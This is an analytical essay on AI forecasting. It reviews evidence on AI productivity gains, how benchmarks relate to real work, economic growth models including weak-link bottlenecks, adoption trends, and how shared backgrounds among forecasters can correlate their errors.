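METR (2026) found a similar pattern when it surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR worded the question. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

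Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, which weakens the survey. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew how badly developers had misjudged AI in the first trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

The distinction affects Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9%, which relies on a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their present work would have taken without AI, which exaggerates the gain. If the real gain in value were twofold, each ECI point would add only about 4%, much further below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

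### Work outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI on nine other benchmarks. Human time predicted difficulty well in competitive programming. But video length barely predicted how well models answered questions about a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for videos under two minutes and 67% for those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. On a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

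The comparison's 2025 figures also include an example of each kind of gap. Time horizons for using a computer through its ordinary interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate, so this work was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months, so it was falling further behind. Except for driving, the figures come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real tasks in the same field. METR did not know how much easier, or whether that gap was growing.

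Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 models attempt examples of 6,648 tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. People with experience of the work judged that a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. From the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered success to about 53%. The slope estimated from METR's data was four times as steep, which would lower success to about 34%. In roughly half the job families, including law and healthcare support, length had no detectable effect.

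When the curve is this flat, a gain of only two percentage points near a 60% success rate is enough to double the time horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They therefore prefer to track success rates. If past progress continues, which they regard as a fast scenario, they expect AI to succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, at a minimally acceptable standard.

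Their design may also have made the curve flatter. Each prompt contained all the information the models needed, and their answers could be no longer than 700 words. If a task takes a person three days and ends in a page of text, much of that time may go on finding information and talking to colleagues, which the models didn't have to do. Mertens and colleagues accept that they left out tasks of this kind. They doubt that errors in the reported task lengths explain the difference from METR's results, because the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5.

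Two tests of paid work, both published in October 2025, gave very different impressions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, took tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their finished work. It also found that scores were rising roughly linearly and that models performed better when given more context.

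The other test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), measured how often AI agents could complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. A model can produce a document as good as an expert's when it has the right materials and a clear request, but still fail a larger project because one part is missing or unusable. Developers have since released several generations of models, so neither test's result describes what AI can do now.

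### Research and laboratory work

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work much closer to what the AI Futures Project wants to predict. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

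Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. Still, the result fits a forecast in which AI takes over research engineering well before it can run a research project. A benchmark such as RE-Bench, which gives each attempt a numerical score, mostly tests the engineering.

In a biology trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (about five). A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The trial makes a very large benefit from those models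 unlikely, but leaves open whether they helped at all and whether newer ones would.

### When tests understate ability

In most of these comparisons, test scores seem to overstate what AI can do, but they can also understate it. In April 2026, METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. At about that time, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

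Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, reported in July 2026 that he had used AI agents to port it (rewrite it for another language or system while keeping what it does). This was a large project on software that other developers rely on, so sceptics can't dismiss it as an artificial benchmark. But the report is Sumner's own account of a project he chose and supervised, and it doesn't show how often similar projects fail.

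In both rebuilding and porting, the existing program defines what the new one should do, and an agent can compare the two as often as needed. These tasks are very long, clearly specified and easy to check. They count against the idea that length alone makes a task too hard for AI agents, but they are weak evidence about how agents would do at work where the goal is vague or important facts haven't been written down.

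How much this matters depends on the forecast. Someone predicting when AI will take over the engineering at an AI company can reasonably give these results weight, because much of that work also has a clear target, such as making a training run faster. There is much less reason to rely on them when predicting the automation of office work. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the benchmarks it compared.

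### Connecting scores to outcomes

METR's latest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gets around people's reluctance to work without AI by giving it to every participant. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

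This was a pilot with a single task, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. But researchers could repeat it with several pairs of models and compare the speed-ups with the differences in ECI score. That would measure the productivity gain per ECI point, which Cunningham and colleagues had to take from staff surveys. Some of the tasks would need to have no numerical target, or the experiment would miss the same kind of work that the benchmarks miss.

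Researchers could also record how long people spend instructing an AI, waiting for it, checking its work and correcting it. A forecaster could use those times to convert a success rate into hours saved, as in the example of the calendar bug. If maintainers reviewed a sample of code changes from each new model, she could also see whether the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable code was closing. The problems given to the models would have to be newer than their training data.

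Value is the hardest outcome to measure. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge it better than the people using the tools. It also asked workers what share of their salary they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%. Since nobody had to pay, METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access.

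## From capable systems to economic change

Forecasters can't predict when AI will change the economy just from knowing exactly how many hours it saves a software developer. Other firms also have to start using AI, often after reorganising their work, and the gain then depends on how much of that work AI can't do.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

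### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them. People and firms then decide whether to adopt those products, and wider diffusion may require firms, laws and social norms to change. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main obstacles.

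| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with users | Capable systems may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

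Time horizons and the ECI belong in the first row. Scores on both can rise quickly while the other three stages take years.

Product development is slow when a system has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could only expand testing as fast as safety allowed. A sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a health software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors were already treating.

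Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, measured by intensity of use, generative AI may have been adopted more slowly than personal computers.

Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Each industry had to discover these changes by experiment.

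The comparison may exaggerate the delay for AI, since an office can adopt new software without rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access is only one step in adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But a better product can remove a barrier quickly. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically.

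Critics also doubt that a slow start tells us much about what follows. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's own view is hard to test at any particular date, because they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 and attach no probabilities to their predictions. They still forecast that change will take decades, but many years of surprising developments might not refute that.

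### The share of tasks times the saving

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the size of the effect over ten years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how small improvements in parts of an economy add up:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The share is measured by how much the tasks contribute to GDP. If tasks worth 20% of GDP become 25% cheaper, productivity rises by 5%. Similarly, the estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for August 2024 puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is the share of working hours multiplied by a 25% saving.

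Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. For example, AI would have this effect if it made 5% of the economy's tasks 13% cheaper. He thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, using different inputs, calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his. That is roughly 7% over a decade, which would require AI to make, for example, a quarter of all tasks 28% cheaper. Acemoglu's estimate therefore depends on how much work AI will affect by the mid-2030s, which is what the forecasters dispute.

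*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation omits AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists and engineers make discoveries faster, productivity may keep growing faster year after year, and the post suggests that even moderate changes in research could double productivity growth. Multiplying tasks by savings captures a one-time fall in costs, so the method is a poor guide to a future in which AI does much of the research, though it is better suited to the tools that firms already have.

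### When the remaining tasks hold everything back

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, assume much more capable AI and still find that growth may accelerate slowly. They attribute this to "weak links", the tasks that people still have to do after machines become very good at the rest.

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI halves the time needed for 80% of it. Those eight hours become four, but the other two stay the same, so the whole job takes six hours, 40% less than before. Even if AI later does its part instantly, the job will still take two hours.

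An economy has more ways to adjust than a single job, because buyers can switch to whatever becomes cheap. How far they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same kind of number that determines whether researchers can replace experimental compute. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, with an elasticity of σ:

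new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies the formula to software, to all cognitive work and to nearly the whole economy.

| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (one third) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01x | 1.19x | 3.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.02x | 1.5x | 20x |
| 0.75 | 1.06x | 3.4x | 8,000x |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. With that value, perfect automation of all cognitive work raises output by only 19% (they print 18%, but their formula gives 19%). With an elasticity of 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output.

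The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, which means people who lose cognitive jobs produce nothing elsewhere. Cognitive workers earn half of all labour income in this example. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain would be about 48% under the same assumptions. Retraining would take time, so 19% may be closer to the short-run effect.

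Jones and Tonetti then simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, in research as well as production. They estimate that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. If this continues, growth would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

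In the computer sector, the gap was 9.5 points. If the whole economy behaved like that sector, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. However, growth in this simulation starts at 4.2% a year, about twice as fast as the economy has actually grown.

If people always had to do 3% of the tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, though, this path looks the same for about 75 years as one that ends in full automation. Current growth figures therefore can't show which path the economy is on, just as METR's data can't rule out a distant plateau.

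The simulation depends on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as they measured, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Its general argument about bottlenecks is much stronger than its dates, because it depends only on tasks being poor substitutes for one another.

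Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he still expects rapid progress in AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only when machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

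### What the forecasters' model assumes

Epoch AI published its own growth model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in March 2025. The first of its three parts turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automated work, an approach partly inspired by Cotra. With more compute, AI can do a larger share of tasks and supply more digital workers for each of them. The third part calculates the economy's output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

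Growth can therefore reinforce itself. AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips allow more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation similarly leads to new ideas, which make further automation possible. Both models can produce explosive growth if machines learn to do everything.

GATE includes bottlenecks too. Its users can change how strongly AI and human work complement each other, how much effective compute full automation requires, how quickly companies can add capital and how efficient hardware can become. Someone who thinks people are hard to replace can enter that assumption and should get a forecast of much slower growth. As with Biological Anchors, the answer therefore depends heavily on who chooses the inputs.

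The disagreement comes mainly from a few of these inputs, including when AI will be able to do every essential task, if it ever can. A forecaster who expects this by 2035 doesn't expect weak links to be permanent, whereas Jones and Tonetti argue that even a few remaining tasks can hold back the whole economy. The elasticity matters most before that point, when some tasks still need people. How fast machines improve determines how long that period lasts.

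Expectations also differ about what happens to displaced workers. GATE includes two extremes, one in which they move smoothly into the remaining jobs and another in which they leave the labour force for good. The first makes bottlenecks easier to overcome because more people are available to do the work AI can't do.

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would add the time firms need to reorganise. GATE makes it costly to expand the stock of chips and other capital quickly, but this is a poor substitute for modelling delays like the decades factory owners spent learning to use electricity. The model also assumes a single planner who makes the best investment decisions for society, normally with perfect foresight. Optional settings let the planner undervalue research or learn gradually how much compute automation needs, but even then the modelled economy is unusually well run.

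Epoch AI acknowledges several other simplifications in GATE. The list of tasks is fixed, so people never invent new kinds of work, and the model doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. It also relies on the single multiplier for algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on. Some omissions, such as productivity growth unrelated to AI, should make the projected growth too slow.

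These choices produce very different expectations. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts the large effects that AI company leaders expect within decades, or even years, with a projection by Jones and Tonetti that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger expects automation sooner. The economy would double in less than six years at 13% growth and in under three at 30%.

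### More code, fewer extra products

Software companies provide an early test because AI is better at programming than at most other work and developers adopted it quickly. If weak links matter, the number of finished products should rise much less than the amount of code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found roughly this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on their use of AI. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits (saved sets of changes to a program) rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

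The gains were much smaller further along the production process. MIT Sloan's summary of the study reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

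Suppose, in a simple version of the weak-link formula, that releases depend on coding and on a fixed amount of human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If 180% more coding produces 30% more releases, then unlimited coding would produce only about 33% more than the original number. Almost all the gain available from coding would already have arrived, and further progress would depend on speeding up the human work.

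The comparison is limited because developers who adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't remove. Commits are also a crude measure, since an agent can split the same work into more of them. Some new projects may need longer to reach a release. None of this explains why total app use didn't rise, but people have only so much time for apps, so a better app may take users from another. Software that companies write for their own use would not appear in those marketplaces.

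Review seems to be one of the bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company with a "2x mandate". Pull requests, the batches of code changes that developers submit for approval, reached 2.09 times their baseline, which met the mandate but created more code to review. Chen and Stratton's finding that AI agents lengthen reviews is further evidence of this bottleneck. A mandate also gives employees a reason to split their work into smaller requests, so the increase in requests probably overstates the increase in useful work.

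### Slow adoption and fast revenue

Outside software, AI adoption in the United States looks gradual. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on results from a single Census question cited in both *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026).

If adoption follows an ordinary S-curve at that pace, half of firms will use AI in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. These estimates are rough, because two survey results can't establish the shape of a curve. They suggest that even basic use could take a decade to become nearly universal, and firms may then need more time to reorganise.

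AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).

These trends are compatible. The survey counts a firm once, whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for advice or thousands of agents write its software. Existing customers can therefore spend far more without changing the survey result. OpenAI also sells to consumers and to firms in other countries. The survey alone does not capture this growing intensity of use, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider essential to measuring adoption.

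Revenue is still an imperfect measure of economic change. Customers presumably expect to gain at least as much as they pay, but some of them are experimenting and may be disappointed. OpenAI's $40 billion is also only a little over 0.1% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP. If its revenue doubled every year, it would take about three more years to reach 1%.

### If AI research comes first

Forecasters reply that present adoption rates are weak evidence about future ones, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research straight away, without waiting for hospitals, law firms or regulators. If this speeds up AI progress enough, the systems that reach the rest of the economy will be far more capable than the ones firms are slowly adopting now. They might learn a company's unwritten habits on the job, as a new employee does, and help redesign its work. Adoption could then speed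 up suddenly after years of slow growth.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will diffuse slowly or that AI progress has strict speed limits. Scott Alexander, who wrote the response, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned AI improving itself. He regards self-improvement as a central point of disagreement.

Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario doesn't answer this argument. Their model lets machines take over research, but it assumes research needs the same mixture of tasks as the rest of the economy, so research is automated at the same pace as nursing and construction. The model therefore can't represent the forecasters' expectation that AI research will be automated years earlier. Research has weak links too, such as experimental compute, but they differ from those in a hospital.

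Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. New medical knowledge requires trials on people, and society will not allow those to expand without limit. A company's data may be too sensitive to share. In law, both sides can use AI to produce more and better arguments, which makes lawyers more productive without making justice cheaper or fairer. They also point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

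This argument is persuasive for medicine and aviation, where companies need permission to move faster. It is weaker for work that a company can do entirely on computers and sell to willing customers. More capable AI could also reduce some of the outside limits, for instance by making a product reliable enough to need less supervision. Neither side has established how much of the economy falls into each group.

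Part of their answer is also out of date. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better successors. A year later, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. People still direct the research there, and Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automation would play a gradually larger role in AI development, so METR's finding doesn't refute them. But it makes it more plausible that AI will change research first and the wider economy later, as the forecasters expect. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

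AI could become dangerous before it adds much to economic growth. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring some of its dangers forward, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that writes excellent software might add little to GDP while people still do the rest of the work, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

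## Shared background and correlated errors

Comparing AI forecasts from several groups helps protect readers against any one group's mistakes only if the groups make different mistakes. If some overestimate the growth of compute while others underestimate how quickly firms adopt AI, their errors partly cancel. Critics think the groups are likely to make the same mistakes, because many AI forecasters belong to the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities or work closely with people who do.

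Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes effective altruists as people who use reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community to help people form true beliefs and make good decisions. Some members of both groups are longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

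*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* examines an unusual habit in how effective altruists think, the use of explicit probabilities. Someone who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 has made a claim that others can later score. But numbers spread more easily than arguments, and people can repeat the 30% without checking the reasoning behind it.

The effective altruist and rationalist communities have several links to forecasting groups. Open Philanthropy, which Brennan counts among the large effective altruist funders, published Biological Anchors and paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, is one of the best-known rationalist bloggers. In *Open Thread 419*, Alexander congratulates Peter Wildeford, a leader at two effective altruist organisations, on winning the forecasting contest that Astral Codex Ten holds with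 the website Metaculus. Wildeford came first out of 2,975 people, so his background has not stopped him from forecasting well, at least on questions that resolve within a year.

### The critique of the worldview

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, and four colleagues argue that people concerned with AI safety form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that they see as reinforcing one another: forecasting, online forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and ends up building language models, while still reading the forums' research in the evenings.

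In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they read the same few books. Much of their research appears on forums without peer review, and others build on it very quickly. The community also has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

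Ahmed also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If people follow that advice, outsiders can't tell which sources share a background. This complaint applies less to the main forecasting groups. Epoch AI, for example, publishes a list of its funders.

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much harsher charge. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern enhancing human beings, settling space and creating superhuman minds. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, says that much of the drive to build AGI has its moral roots in 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement's language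 of safety helps companies evade accountability.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) describes their evidence as writings by leading figures, reporting on financial ties, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres also compare the movement to a religion, because its members expect AGI to bring either paradise or doom. Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of why the leading AI companies exist, but accepted that many of the companies' employees reject these visions or don't know about them.

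Brennan finds the label useful for identifying premises that opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine its course. Brennan objects that Torres usually treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or colonise space. The Breakthrough Institute's *Effective Altruism Isn’t Unworkably Longtermist or Anti-Institutionalist* reports an August 2022 estimate that longtermist projects received less than a third of the movement's funding.

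Whether a worldview is objectionable is a separate question from whether it makes forecasts inaccurate. A forecaster could have repugnant opinions about human enhancement and still be right about when AI will write all of a company's code. The evidence Jaiswal describes concerns history, ideas and money, and includes no comparisons of forecasts with outcomes.

Some of the critique does bear on accuracy. People who long for an event, or dread it, may come to expect it too soon. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything. If so, a date for AGI has no clear meaning. Forecasters can partly avoid this by predicting something narrower, such as the superhuman coder in the AI 2027 model.

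Brennan thinks the real disagreement with longtermists is factual. On this view, whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years. This answers the moral charge better than it answers Ahmed, who is partly concerned with how people come to hold such beliefs.

### Why twenty forecasts can be worth less than two

Suppose 20 forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive, and each one's error has a standard deviation σ of 10 years. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then for n forecasters

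variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula divides each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private part because the forecasters' separate mistakes tend to cancel. It leaves the shared part unchanged, no matter how many forecasters are included.

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the mean of the 20 forecasts has an error of 10 ÷ √20, or 2.2 years. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/20) = 62, and the error is 7.9 years. That is as accurate as the average of 1.6 independent forecasters (100 ÷ 62). Adding a million more forecasters with equally correlated errors would reduce the error only to 7.7 years.

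| Correlation | Error of the mean of 20 forecasts | Equivalent independent forecasters | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 years | 20 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.8 years | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 years | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.9 years | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, a 20-person panel is worth about seven independent forecasters. The 0.6 correlation is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one for AGI forecasts. Measuring it would take many forecasts by the same people on questions with known answers, and AGI's first arrival can supply only one such question.

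Disagreement between forecasters doesn't reveal the shared error either. At a correlation of 0.6, the 20 dates would have a standard deviation of only about 6.3 years, because the shared error moves them all in the same direction. Someone who assumed the dates were independent would calculate the error of their average as 6.3 ÷ √20, or 1.4 years, which is less than a fifth of the true figure.

One forecaster with a different background can therefore greatly reduce a panel's error. Suppose an outsider's typical error is also 10 years but is unrelated to the insiders' errors. Giving the outsider 38% of the weight reduces the error of the combined forecast from 7.9 years to 6.2, more than any number of additional insiders could achieve. If the outsider has the same weight as each of the 20 insiders, the error falls only to 7.5 years.

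Agreement among people with a shared background isn't suspicious in itself. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they use the same correct theory. Critics of AI forecasting therefore need some reason to think that what the forecasters share is wrong, or at least untested.

### How forecasters come to share errors

Shared data is the most obvious source of correlated errors. Many forecasts rely on Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress or on METR's time horizons, so an error in either one affects every forecast that uses it. A shared method can also cause correlated errors. Open Philanthropy and Metaculus once sponsored a tournament on AI progress in which each question attracted 25 to 35 forecasters. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* criticizes the tournament's long-range round because most of the skill seemed to lie in extrapolating a trend and putting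 a range around it. When forecasters all extrapolate the same trend, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Deference is harder to avoid because it is often sensible. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who understand the arguments she cares about and have much more practical experience with the best AI systems. This may well improve her forecast, but it also means her forecast adds less evidence for anyone who has already seen theirs.

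Suppose 20 forecasters start with independent errors, typically of 10 years, and each moves their estimate halfway towards that of the same respected expert, whose typical error is also 10 years. Each forecaster's typical error falls to 7.1 years, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.5, so the typical error of their average rises from 2.2 years to 5.1. If they also published the estimates they had made before deferring, someone else could average those instead.

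A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated in less than two and a half years and a 50% chance in less than five, and adds that deferring to other experts doesn't move these dates much later. This preserves the commenter's own judgement, but if people in the community share an error, experts outside it have little chance to correct the forecast.

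Recruitment can also narrow the range of opinion. In 2025, three Epoch AI researchers left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. The move angered some effective altruists. When people suggested stronger norms against forecasters starting AI companies, one objection was that such norms would select for intellectual conformity. Researchers who disagree with a community about the dangers of AI are less likely to accept its rules about where they may work, and some also disagree about when AGI will arrive.

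Forecasters also share early drafts with one another. The AI 2027 team collected comments from more than 100 people before publication, and at least one forum member gave titotal feedback on a draft of the critique. Such comments catch mistakes, but a reviewer who sees "2027" before making an estimate may choose a date closer to 2027 than they otherwise would. The social pressure that critics suspected had influenced Biological Anchors would have a similar effect.

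Even people who never speak to each other can have correlated errors if the same belief led them to study the question. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 able researchers think AGI will arrive within ten years and 800 think it will take longer. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second become full-time forecasters, 20 forecasters will expect AGI within ten years and 8 won't. A view held by 20% of researchers would then be held by 71% of forecasters, without anyone changing their mind. The same figures are also consistent with the 200 having looked at the evidence more closely and being right.

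### Disagreement inside the community

Insiders often give different dates, so their shared background does not determine their forecasts. In a published discussion in November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared, Erdil expected AI to replace remote workers completely in about 2045.

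Forecasters can share data and still reach different conclusions. Erdil and the AI Futures Project used much of the same data, but their forecast dates were roughly two decades apart. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development without much more compute, and about how many human abilities it still lacked.

Forecasters who disagree widely about dates can still share an error, just as Yudkowsky and Andreessen can oppose each other while sharing premises. Both Erdil and Kokotajlo treated growth in compute as a major cause of progress, and both expected AI eventually to do nearly all human work. If either assumption is wrong, both forecasts are wrong. Erdil's change from about 2063 to about 2045 could reflect new evidence or the influence of the people around him, and the dates alone can't show which.

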